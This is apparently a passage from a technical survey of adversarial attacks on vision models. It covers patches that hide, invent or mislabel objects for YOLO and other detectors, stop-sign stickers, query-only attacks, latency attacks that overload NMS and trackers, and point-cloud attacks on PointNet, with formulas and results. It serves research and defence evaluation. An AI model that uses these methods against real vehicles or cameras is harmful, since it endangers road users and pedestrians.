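| Lowers "person" probability | 77.6 |
| Lowers the product | 39.3 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5 |

The first row is 100% because YOLOv2's own detections in the unaltered photographs served as the correct answers. Lowering the class probability worked worst because it tended to replace "person" with another class. One patch made with the product came to look like a teddy bear, which is one of COCO's classes. Thys and colleagues say such a patch transfers less well to a detector that wasn't trained to recognize teddy bears.

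Newer YOLO heads leave an attacker only the class scores to target. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) attacks YOLOv10 by minimising the highest raw class score across both of the network's heads, although normally only one runs after training. Targeting both would also suit an attacker who doesn't know which head a particular vehicle uses.

The poor 2019 result for class scores probably doesn't apply to these models, because they don't use YOLOv2's softmax and the "person" score can fall without another class's score rising. In these models, a score of 0.72 corresponds to a raw output of about 0.9 and a score of 0.25 to about −1.1, so hiding the pedestrian means lowering the raw output by about 2 in every box that fits the pedestrian.

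### Appearing and mislabelling

An appearing attack has to raise only one box above the threshold, which is in principle easier than lowering all of them, but that box needs both a high confidence and the right class. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used a loss that first raises a box's confidence to 0.2 and then focuses on raising its probability of "stop sign". Their copy of YOLOv2 kept boxes with a score of at least 0.1, so a confidence of 0.2 and a class probability of 0.5 were just enough.

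Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, put both parts into one sum for YOLOv3:

(1 − C) + β · Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

C is the confidence of the box where the attacker's poster appears, pⱼ is the probability of class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the class the attacker wants and 0 for all others. The constant β balances the two parts. The poster moves through the image as the camera approaches, so the attack must recompute the poster's grid cell for every frame. In a head without objectness, the first part disappears and the attack only has to raise one class score.

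A mislabelling attack tries to keep the box in place while raising a wrong class's score above the right one's. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) did this to traffic-light detectors based on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, using patches trained with a loss on the class scores and a penalty for rough patterns. On one dataset, the labels flipped reliably and no extra lights appeared. On two others, some lights went undetected and the detectors reported lights on the patch. A patch meant to turn red arrows into green ones also caused errors on other kinds of green arrow. YOLOv7 was slightly easier to fool than YOLOv8. The aims of hiding, inventing and mislabelling objects are easy to separate in a formula, but an attack designed for one can produce another.

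### Surviving the printer, the distance and the light

The printer, daylight and camera lens all change a printed pattern before it reaches the network. Distance alone can erase fine detail. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans 150 pixels at 5 metres but only 30 at 25 metres. At 25 metres, each pixel covers 2.5 centimetres of the sign, so a pattern of 1-centimetre black and white squares blurs into grey.

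The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which means optimising the pattern for the average of many simulated views instead of for one photograph. In the form that Lee and Kolter use, the attacker solves:

maximise E[L(θ, A(δ, x, t), y)] over patches δ

The function A applies a random transformation t, such as a new size, angle, position or brightness, to the patch and pastes it into a photograph x. E is the average over photographs and transformations, and L is the detector's loss. Every step must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through the simulated camera to the patch.

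Suppose one change to a pattern lowers the stop-sign score by 0.30 at 5 metres but raises it by 0.20 at 15 metres, and another lowers it by 0.10 at both distances. An attack optimised only for the 5-metre view selects the first change. EOT averages over both distances, so it selects the second, which lowers the average score by 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the first.

An adversarial pattern designed to work across many scenes is weaker in any one of them than a pattern designed for that scene. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this on simulated images of vehicles from above, using a network that labels every pixel. When they optimised a separate pattern in printable colours for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 10. The comparison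 overstates the gap somewhat, since the individual patterns didn't have to survive simulated printing.

Two penalties deal with the printer and the lens. Thys and colleagues minimise:

L = L(objectness) + α · L(print) + β · L(smooth)

L(print) adds up the distances between each patch pixel's colour and the nearest colour in a list of printable ones. L(smooth), called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is small for broad patches of colour and large for speckle. Eykholt and colleagues first penalised the overall size of the change, which gave pixelated patterns that failed at a distance. Total variation gave smoother patterns that worked from further away. In their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) report that attacks in the field commonly combine the same two ingredients, a task loss averaged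 over simulated views and a physical loss that keeps the pattern printable.

The list of printable colours is usually generic, but Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and allowed only those their own printer could reproduce. This raised the attack's success rate on three of six networks that label every pixel from a fixed list of classes, but lowered it on YOLOv8n from 6.3% with evenly spaced digital colours to 4.1%. A control patch of the same size reached 3.7%. They had optimised the attack on two other networks and tested whether it transferred to YOLOv8n. A trial with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the modest success rate predicted by their simulation.

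### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether a physical object could fool a detector. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) cropped stop signs from 100 photographs, altered them with three standard methods, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign.

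| Printed sign | At 0.5 m (%) | At 1.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| One gradient step | 57 | 29 |
| Many gradient steps | 29 | 27 |
| Search for the smallest change | 34 | 33 |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate up close, and none had any effect from a metre further back. Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the others. They concluded that the attacks would pose little danger to a car that relies on the majority of recent frames.

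The experiment had two weaknesses. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, leaving few detections for an attack to suppress. The loss also pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including box coordinates, so most of the optimisation went into outputs that don't affect whether YOLO detects a stop sign. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the second weakness.

Another team, including Eykholt and Evtimov, had made posters and stickers that caused road-sign classifiers to misread real stop signs from many angles. In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

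Lu and colleagues' explanation was that the classifiers had received each sign as a tight crop, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. Cropping and resizing make near and far signs look much the same, so the pattern did not need to work at different apparent sizes. A detector searches the whole scene, places its boxes inexactly and also uses an object's surroundings. They argued only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors were immune.

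Eykholt and colleagues responded in 2018 with signs designed to fool a detector. They optimised the pattern only to lower the detector's stop-sign probability, without constraining its other outputs. They also placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, because early patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, where different grid cells respond to it. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

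| Attack | YOLOv2, indoors (%) | YOLOv2, outdoors (%) | Faster R-CNN, indoors (%) | Faster R-CNN, outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Two stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

Eykholt and colleagues made the patterns using YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN columns show how well the patterns transfer to another model. Faster R-CNN reported a sign only when its confidence was above 80%, which makes signs easier to hide. An appearing attack, which used stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLOv2 detect stop signs that weren't there, was less reliable. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers had spent much less time on this attack.

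The signs showed that a physical pattern could evidently fool a standard detector across a range of distances, but not that a car would run a stop sign. Each figure comes from a few seconds of video that began about nine metres away, with no comparison rate for an unaltered sign. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to later work.

### Stop signs from 25 metres

Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 25 metres and the viewing angle to 60 degrees, with stickers covering 20% to 25% of the sign. To hide the sign from YOLOv3, they minimize a loss that combines the confidence, the stop-sign probability and 1/D, where D measures how much the pattern changes the sign's features in the network's hidden layers, before YOLOv3 computes any boxes. For a camera facing the sign, adding 1/D raised the average success rate from 53% to 60%.

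Zhao and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the backgrounds used during optimisation. They placed the sign where one would stand in street scenes, rather than on random backgrounds, which raised the success rate from 31% to 53%. This helped because YOLOv3 uses context, which also means that indoor tests of traffic signs overstate an attack's success outdoors. YOLOv3 missed an altered sign on its pole in 92% of frames indoors but 53% outdoors. Removing the pole raised the outdoor figure to 77%.

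The appearing attack uses a poster with one pattern nested inside another. The whole poster appears as a small object in the image when the camera is far away, but only its centre does when the camera is close. Both patterns target the part of YOLOv3 that detects small objects, which is the easiest to fool because it has the fewest pixels to use.

The hiding attack worked better at a distance, while the appearing attack worked better up close. Hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15, because a nearby sign is easier to recognise despite the stickers. The appearing attack's success rate exceeded 98% at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day and fell with distance, as the camera lost the details that made YOLOv3 detect the poster as a sign.

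Zhao and colleagues also filmed with a phone from a car that a person drove past the sign, and ran YOLOv3 on the recordings.

| Attack and speed | Straight road (%) | Turning at a crossroads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75 | 64 |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72 | 60 |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63 | 81 |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76 | 78 |

Speed made little difference. These figures are shares of frames, and in the hiding attack the detector missed the sign mostly at long range, so a car using it would be more likely to notice the sign late than to miss it entirely. Outdoors, most hiding patterns made on YOLOv3 worked on other detectors in fewer than 20% of frames, while patterns made on Faster R-CNN worked in 58% to 78%.

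### A patch on a person, and a patch on nothing

People vary more in appearance than stop signs do, so Thys and colleagues optimised a single patch on photographs of many pedestrians. They used YOLOv2 to find the people, pasted the patch at a fixed place in each box with random changes of size, angle, noise and brightness, and adjusted it to lower the highest objectness score in the patched image. A person holds the printed patch, about 40 centimetres square, in front of the body.

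The patch has to be in the right place. In most of the photographs where YOLOv2 still found the person, the patch was off-centre, a position it never had during optimisation. Thys and colleagues offer a video of the printed patch but no success rate, so the 26% in the table is a digital result. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

Lee and Kolter's patch can hide objects without overlapping them. An earlier attack, DPatch, was designed to make detectors report an object at the patch and miss the others. Lee and Kolter argue that this does little to suppress the other detections, because the detector can report both the patch and everything else. They instead maximise YOLOv3's training loss, which grows most when the network misses every real object in the scene. The patch covers between 4% and 8% of the image.

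| Confidence threshold | mAP, no patch | mAP, DPatch | mAP, Lee and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The middle column serves as a baseline. Lee and Kolter report that DPatch with valid colours does hardly better than a random picture, so about 15 points of the loss probably come from having any patch in the image, including one that happens to cover an object. The remaining 20 to 26 points come from the optimisation. The classes that matter most on a road kept the highest average precision, with "car" at 34.7 at the lowest threshold and "person" at 23.1 at the highest.

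Lee and Kolter also printed the patch and held it up to a webcam. It removed detections of nearby objects, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on objects further away and did not remove high-confidence detections. Lee and Kolter raise the possibility that a poster on a pavement could stop a car from detecting anything in the street, but this would require a much stronger effect than the webcam test showed.

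### One patch for several detectors

Each of these patches works best against one detector, and an attacker seldom knows which detector a vehicle runs. AdvAD, a 2026 method from Zhu and colleagues, optimises one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. Its loss multiplies objectness by a class loss and adds total variation. During optimisation, it keeps adjusting each detector's weight so that neither dominates, and it blanks out random parts of the patch so that the effect doesn't depend on a few pixels.

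Zhu and colleagues also tried other pairs of detectors. In each case, the third detector shows how well the patch transfers.

| Patch made on | Unseen detector | mAP, grey patch | mAP, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD | 56.9 | 32.1 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 33.9 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 28.2 |

When YOLOv5 was among the detectors used for optimisation, its mAP fell to 23.6, less than five points lower than when it was left out. Removing the changing weights, which the paper presents as a main contribution, raises mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Removing the smoothness penalty has a larger effect, at least on Faster R-CNN, whose mAP rises by 8.5 points. The evidence that AdvAD works in the physical world is limited, because Zhu and colleagues show photographs of printed patches working but give no success rates for them.

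*AdvSerial* (2026), which studied roadside cameras that watch pedestrians, found a sharper divide between types of detector. A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patches made on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%. Patches made on a transformer detector worked on YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO models worked on the transformer 16% to 62% of the time. An attacker who expects YOLO in the vehicle may therefore succeed with a patch made on another type of detector.

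### Working from scores alone

An attacker who can query the detector needs no substitute. PatchBandit, from MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, uses nothing but the boxes, labels and scores that the detector returns. It repeats three operations:

1. Pick a place for the patch, favouring places like those where earlier attempts did well.
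2. Try small random changes to the pattern, read the new scores, and move the pattern towards the changes that lowered the score most. This estimates the gradient without the weights.
3. Enlarge the patch if progress has stalled.

An attack succeeds if it achieves "strict suppression", the paper's term for lowering the confidence of the originally highest-scoring class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. Both conditions must hold in the plain image, not just on average over simulated views.

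| Detector | Strict suppression (%) | Median patch area (% of image) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5 | 8.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7 | 0.9 |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1 | 8.3 |

The lower figure for YOLOS is consistent with the weak transfer to transformers in AdvSerial. However, this attack queries the victim model directly, so the transformer itself seems to have been harder to fool. Strict suppression covers mislabelling as well as hiding. In one image, the patch changed the detector's label for a boat from "boat", with a score of 0.91, to "cat", with a score of 0.92.

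MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the median number of queries as 1,079 in one table and 49 in another for YOLOv5, and as 177 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. Both pairs differ by a factor of 22, so the smaller numbers probably count rounds of about 22 queries each. They claim to need over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack that used 110,000, but with 1,079 queries the saving is about a hundredfold. The typical drop in confidence for Faster R-CNN, 0.075, is also hard to reconcile with the required drop of 0.25 and the success rate of 90%. Choosing the place by the features of the scene, the first operation above, made no clear difference, since a version without those features reached 78.9% on YOLOv5.

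The larger obstacle to attacking a moving vehicle is that each patch is made for one image. By the time an attacker has sent a thousand queries about a frame, the car has moved. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed one patch made for a bottle and photographed it in four arrangements. YOLOv5 labeled the original bottle a chair in one arrangement and a television in another. With the patch on two new bottles, it still detected a bottle but in the wrong place.

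### YOLO11, YOLO12 and YOLO26

Much of this evidence concerns models that were already old when the attacks appeared, and YOLOv5 is still the most common target in 2026. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* has the broadest comparison of newer versions. It covers people in splinter-like patterns of a few camouflage colours. The colours are fixed, and the optimisation moves only the borders between them.

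The pattern had little effect as an ordinary patch on people in COCO photographs. YOLOv10's average precision was 0.39 to 0.42 with an optimised pattern, compared with 0.45 with a random one. When the pattern covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, average precision fell from between 0.59 and 0.70 to between 0.26 and 0.29. These patterns were made on YOLOv10 alone, but they also lowered the average precision of models from the YOLOv9, YOLO11 and YOLO12 families. The mean loss across all the models was 0.37. The largest YOLOv9 lost least, at 0.18. The smallest YOLO12 was next, at 0.27, partly because the smallest models had less precision to lose. Nobody has yet printed the pattern, and a printer or fabric that shifts the colours could make it ineffective, since repainting a pattern in another palette removed nearly all of its effect.

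Newer versions of YOLO are not reliably harder to fool. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) disguised a stop sign as a clock in a digital 3D scene, without access to the detectors. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 missed the disguised sign in 48% of the views where they had recognised the original, YOLOv8 in 58% and YOLO11 in 63%. With about 120 views per model, the differences between neighbouring versions could be due to chance.

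*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches combined with image noise cut YOLO11's mAP from 45.7 to 25.5. The noise probably caused most of that drop. The patches were made for image classifiers, and they lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 3.3 points on their own, compared with 16 points when combined with the noise.

YOLO12 is the newest version tested in these results. YOLO26 is probably vulnerable to patterns made on YOLOv10, because it has the same pair of heads and those patterns have also worked on neighbouring versions, but no published study has measured this. Retraining YOLO26 on known patches may not be enough to protect it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between hardening YOLOv10 and making new patches against the hardened version, and the later patches generalised better to other detectors than the first patches did.

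## Slowing YOLO down

An energy-latency attack on YOLO usually alters the image so that thousands of candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold, which makes non-maximum suppression (NMS) take much longer. YOLO's network does the same number of calculations for every image of a given size, so NMS is the part of the detector that an altered image can slow down.

### Counting the comparisons

NMS compares boxes in pairs, and n boxes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 50 candidates, and for all 8,400 that a current YOLO model produces from a 640 × 640 image, that makes:

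50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225
8,400 × 8,399 / 2 = 35,275,800

The number of candidates grows 168-fold, and the number of comparisons about 28,800-fold.

The simple version of NMS needs all 35.3 million comparisons only if no box overlaps another enough to delete it. If the highest-scoring box deletes all the others, NMS finishes after 8,399 comparisons. NMS also compares only boxes of the same class, so 8,400 candidates spread evenly over COCO's 80 classes form 436,800 pairs to compare.

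On graphics cards, however, a common implementation of NMS computes the overlap of every pair of boxes before deleting any. According to *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the running time of this implementation depends mainly on how many boxes enter NMS and much less on how many survive. In a test with attacked images, the median time per image was 245 milliseconds when NMS deleted no boxes and 200 when it deleted nearly all.

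Graphics cards also make many comparisons at once, and when there are few boxes, fixed overheads take up most of the time. Delays therefore grow much more slowly than the number of comparisons. In one experiment in *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022), an attack raised the average number of candidates from 80 to 19,200. That is about 58,000 times as many pairs, but NMS took only 17 times as long.

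### Phantom Sponges and Overload

Phantom Sponges adds one fixed pattern to every frame of a video. Shapira and colleagues optimised the pattern on 1,500 driving images with a three-part loss. One part raises the scores of boxes below the threshold, another shrinks boxes so that they overlap less, and the third preserves detections of real objects. They tested the attack on YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, using a laptop-class Quadro T1000 graphics card.

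| Pattern | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Real detections kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Weaker, optimised to keep real detections | 9,000 | 13.0 | 77 |
| Stronger, optimised only for delay | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18 |

The weaker pattern comes closest to delaying YOLO's detections while leaving them correct, and it increased the total time per image by 45%. The stronger pattern, which also hid most real objects, raised the time per frame on 15 video clips from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, cutting the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16.

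Chen and colleagues simplified the attack in Overload. Because the number of candidates matters most, Overload only raises confidence scores, and it concentrates on parts of the image that still have few boxes. YOLOv5 has three anchors at each grid location, so it can produce 25,200 candidates. In the median attacked image, about 24,000 of them entered NMS. The table shows the average time per image for YOLOv5s on four devices.

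| Device | Ordinary images (ms) | Attacked images (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX, a small embedded computer | 23 | 230 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 |
| A10 | 14 | 52 |
| A100 | 16 | 54 |

Overload also reduced mAP almost to zero, so the delayed detections were mostly wrong. The attack computes a separate change for each image, and a batch of 16 took about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card, which is too slow for an attacker to do live for a moving car.

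A car at 50 km/h travels 0.5 metres in the 37.5 milliseconds that Phantom Sponges added per frame, and 2.9 metres in the 207 milliseconds that Overload added on the Jetson. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 2.1 metres during the longer delay. Vehicles would travel these extra distances before reacting if they kept their speed and had no other sensor that reacted sooner.

### Do these delays carry over to other systems?

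A faster graphics card reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can't Slow me Down* that embedded devices run short of computing power under attack, while on desktop cards, most of the time goes to moving data between the card and the main processor.

The YOLO version makes a larger difference. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a Jetson Orin NX, Overload slowed YOLOv5s from 19.2 to 87.7 milliseconds, but YOLOv8s only from 18.2 to 21.7. YOLOv8 has a third as many candidates and therefore at most a ninth as many pairs, which probably explains part of the difference. The attack may also have pushed a smaller share of YOLOv8's candidates over the threshold.

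Patterns also transfer poorly. The Phantom Sponges pattern made on YOLOv5s added no candidates on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, although a pattern optimised on all three slowed all three. Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four NMS attacks more broadly, on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between model sizes, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

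In the re-test, fixed patterns also stopped working on images from a different dataset, including another driving dataset. This conflicts with the video test by Shapira and colleagues, who optimised their pattern on one driving dataset and slowed YOLOv5 on another. An attacker would probably need to know the exact model, and perhaps also need images similar to those from the victim's camera.

### Overloading the tracker

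Many detectors limit how many boxes they report per frame, which restricts an attack's effect on later software. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets around this limit by exploiting the tracker, which keeps a lost object for a number of frames in case it reappears from behind an obstruction. An attacker can show phantom objects in one part of the image, then in another, and bring each group back just before the tracker drops it.

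If the detector reports at most 300 boxes per frame and the tracker remembers lost objects for 30 frames, the tracker could accumulate up to 300 × 30 = 9,000 tracks. Matching 300 new boxes with those tracks takes 2.7 million comparisons, while matching 20 boxes with 20 tracks takes 400.

With YOLOv5 and a simple tracker called SORT running on an RTX 2080 Ti, detection and tracking together took about 21 milliseconds per frame without an attack. They took 199 milliseconds under the Phantom Sponges attack, 411 under Overload and 1,082 under SlowTrack. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in 1,082 milliseconds.

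Ma and colleagues then fed the measured delays into Apollo in a driving simulator. The car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays, in about 30% with delays from the two older attacks, and in none without a delay. The simulation included the delays but not the phantom objects. A later paper, *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), points out that a car that detects many phantoms may stop before it crashes.

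SlowPerception uses projected light instead of edited pixels. It keeps most phantoms out of the tracker's output, but they still fill its memory. In tests on driving datasets with simulated projection, the delay averaged 8.26 seconds, of which NMS accounted for only about 0.02 seconds. The tracker held about 2,700 tracks instead of 26. In physical tests, the delay averaged 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. Printed patches from an earlier attack had caused no measurable delay. SlowPerception is the strongest evidence here that such an attack can work in the physical world, but the attacker still needs the detector's weights.

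### YOLO without NMS

With a one-to-one head, YOLO needs no NMS, so it spends no time comparing candidates. *YOLO26* (Chakrabarty, 2026), a review based on Ultralytics' published material, describes the resulting latency as constant regardless of the number of objects. This is true of the detector, but the latency of the software that receives its boxes still depends on how many objects there are.

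Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested this on YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer detector RT-DETR. They optimised a fixed pattern for each detector to produce as many widely spaced phantoms as possible, applied it digitally to driving images and measured the times on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal in every test, but the trackers slowed down. The table shows the total time relative to unaltered images and the share of frames that missed the 33-millisecond deadline for 30 frames per second. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are common trackers.

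| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Missed (%) | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10n | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0 | 6.90× | 62 |
| YOLOv10n | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0 | 13.54× | 100 |
| YOLO26n | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0 | 3.10× | 0 |
| YOLO26n | OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0 | 5.09× | 72 |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0 | 1.90× | 26 |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0 | 2.19× | 78 |

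When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the usual limit, none of these combinations missed a deadline. At 16/255, all three detectors still met every deadline with ByteTrack, but with OC-SORT, YOLO26 missed 69% of deadlines, YOLOv10 17% and RT-DETR 14%. At 32/255, YOLO26 slowed down less than YOLOv10, partly because the attack produced about 98 detections per frame on YOLO26 and 238 on YOLOv10.

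The slowdown factor alone is a poor measure of danger. With ByteTrack, YOLO26 took three times as long as normal under the strongest attack, yet 99% of frames were ready within 19 milliseconds. A slower computer or tracker would leave less time to spare. Software that combines detections from several sensors or vehicles could also slow down when it receives more objects, but *TrackFlood* did not test this.

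These results apply to YOLO26's one-to-one head. With the head that Ultralytics now uses by default, up to 8,400 candidates can again enter NMS. *TrackFlood* doesn't cover that setup. The small delays that Wang and colleagues measured on YOLOv8s, which has the same number of candidates, are the closest available evidence.

### The price of a limit

The simplest remedy is to limit how many boxes enter NMS. If the software keeps only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates, NMS needs at most 499,500 comparisons, about a seventieth of the maximum for 8,400 candidates. An ordinary driving image in the Phantom Sponges tests had about 80 candidates, so this limit would rarely affect normal driving.

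The limit has to come before the computationally heavy step. Gu, Gao and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a stage from limits on the results leaving it. A maximum of 300 reported detections gives the tracker some protection, but by itself it doesn't reduce the work of NMS, which has already compared the candidates. Stopping NMS after a fixed time does limit the delay, but Shapira and colleagues object that interrupting detection every few frames would achieve much of what the attacker wanted.

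A limit on the boxes entering the tracker has to be much tighter to make a difference. *TrackFlood* measured how many detections such a limit would discard from unaltered images. A limit of ten boxes per frame kept 95% of YOLO26's detections and reduced the attack's slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 times the normal time. A limit of five reduced the slowdown to 1.03 but discarded a third of the detections. RT-DETR reports more boxes per frame, and a limit of ten discarded 58% of them. Some of the discarded boxes may have been false detections, since the test didn't check them against real objects.

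The loss could be worse if an attack were designed around the limit. Suppose the software keeps the ten boxes with the highest scores, and a pedestrian's box scores 0.72. Ten phantoms with scores of 0.9 would push the pedestrian's box off the list. The attack would then hide the pedestrian instead of delaying the output. *TrackFlood* did not test such an adaptive attack. Phantoms can also accumulate even under a tight limit, because ten new boxes per frame can leave 300 tracks in a tracker that remembers 30 frames.

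Wang and colleagues avoid a fixed limit by training the detector on attacked images so that it produces fewer phantoms. On a Jetson Orin NX, this restored the speed to 43 frames per second, from 13. But the training lowered YOLOv5s's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on ordinary images, from 73.3 to 68.9 on PASCAL VOC photographs and from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving images. The drop on driving images is a large loss for a vehicle that may never face such an attack.

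## Misleading PointNet by moving, adding or removing points

PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature, so an attacker can ignore most of a point cloud and concentrate on the few points that determine those values. In the earlier toy case, the pooled vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) gives "car" a score of 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.3. Either adding one point with a third feature of 0.9 or deleting p1 lowers the score to −0.1. An attacker who can only move points could move p4, which supplies no maximum, to a place where its third feature exceeds 0.85 and its other features stay below the maxima. The score would then turn negative.

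Deleting a single point has less effect when the surface is densely sampled. Suppose p1 has ten close neighbours whose first feature is at least 0.88. Deleting p1 then lowers the score by at most 0.02, and the attacker would have to delete all eleven points to bring feature 1 down to 0.5. Adding a point has the same effect as before, because one point is enough to raise a maximum. This difference may be why PointNet tolerates random deletion without special training but tolerates outliers only after training on clouds that contain them.

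### Moving and adding points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, designed attacks on PointNet that later papers still use as a baseline. Each attack starts from a point cloud x and looks for an altered cloud x′ that solves:

minimise f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

The function f serves the same purpose as g in the Carlini-Wagner attack and is zero once the class the attacker wants has the highest logit. D measures how much the cloud has changed, and λ sets the balance between f and D. The researchers searched for a suitable λ in ten steps and kept the smallest change that worked.

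D is the L₂ distance when points only move, and a version of the Hausdorff or Chamfer distance when the attack adds points.

| Distance | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| L₂ | √(Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖²) | moved points |
| Hausdorff | largest value of min ‖x − y‖² | added points y |
| Chamfer | average value of min ‖x − y‖² | added points y |

In the last two rows, the minimum is over all original points x. Xiang and colleagues square the distances and measure only from the new points to the original ones, since the original points stay in place.

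The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances lead to different attacks. If an attacker adds 50 points, each 0.1 from the object, both distances are 0.01. If 49 of the points lie on the object and one lies 0.5 away, the Hausdorff distance rises to 0.25, but the Chamfer distance falls to 0.005. An attack that minimises the Chamfer distance can therefore include a conspicuous outlier. In the experiments, the Chamfer version produced more obvious outliers, while the Hausdorff version added more points.

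Choosing where to add points is hard because a new point could go anywhere in space. The method therefore starts with copies of the object's existing points, preferably its critical points, and shifts them through optimisation. Copies that hardly move don't count as added. Max pooling may explain why critical points make good starting positions. A copy of a critical point ties for the maximum of a feature, so a small shift can raise that feature, whereas a copy of a point far below every maximum can move a little without changing the output, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move it.

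The researchers also added compact clusters of points that could pass for separate objects. They took the 32 most important critical points from each of eight objects of the *target* class, grouped those close together, and started from the largest groups. The optimisation then shrank the clusters and moved them closer to the attacked object. In a variant, the clusters were miniature aeroplanes, meant to represent small drones hovering around the object.

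Xiang and colleagues tested their attacks on 25 objects from each of the ten largest classes of ModelNet40. For each object, they tried to make PointNet assign it to each of the other nine classes, which gave 250 × 9 = 2,250 pairs of object and target class. An attack succeeded only if PointNet output the target class.

| Attack | Points added | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move existing points | 0 | 100 |
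| Add single points, Hausdorff | 88 on average | 100 |
| Add single points, Chamfer | 51 on average | 100 |
| Add one, two or three clusters | 32 per cluster | 78.8, 98.2, 99.3 |
| Add one, two or three aeroplanes | 64 per aeroplane | 54.6, 93.8, 97.3 |

The points moved only slightly. The L₂ distance between the original and altered point clouds averaged 0.30 for objects scaled to a sphere of radius 1. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is about 0.0095 per point, or 2 centimetres on a car with a radius of 2 metres. Sensor noise can be as large, but it doesn't push every point in a chosen direction. Adding a single cluster of points was far more conspicuous. These clusters averaged 0.54 across, more than a quarter of the sphere's diameter, compared with 0.18 for each cluster when three were added.

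### Removing points

A point is either deleted or kept, so deletion has no gradient. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, replace deletion with a gradual movement towards the object's centre, where a point provides little information about the shape. To check this substitute, they compared deleting 100 of 1,024 points with moving the same 100 to the centre. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of cases.

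The saliency score of a point at distance r from the centre is:

s = −r² · ∂L/∂r

A point scores high if moving it inwards would increase L, the loss for the correct label. The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recomputes the scores of the remaining points, and repeats. Recomputing matters because after a point is deleted, a neighbour may supply the maximum in its place.

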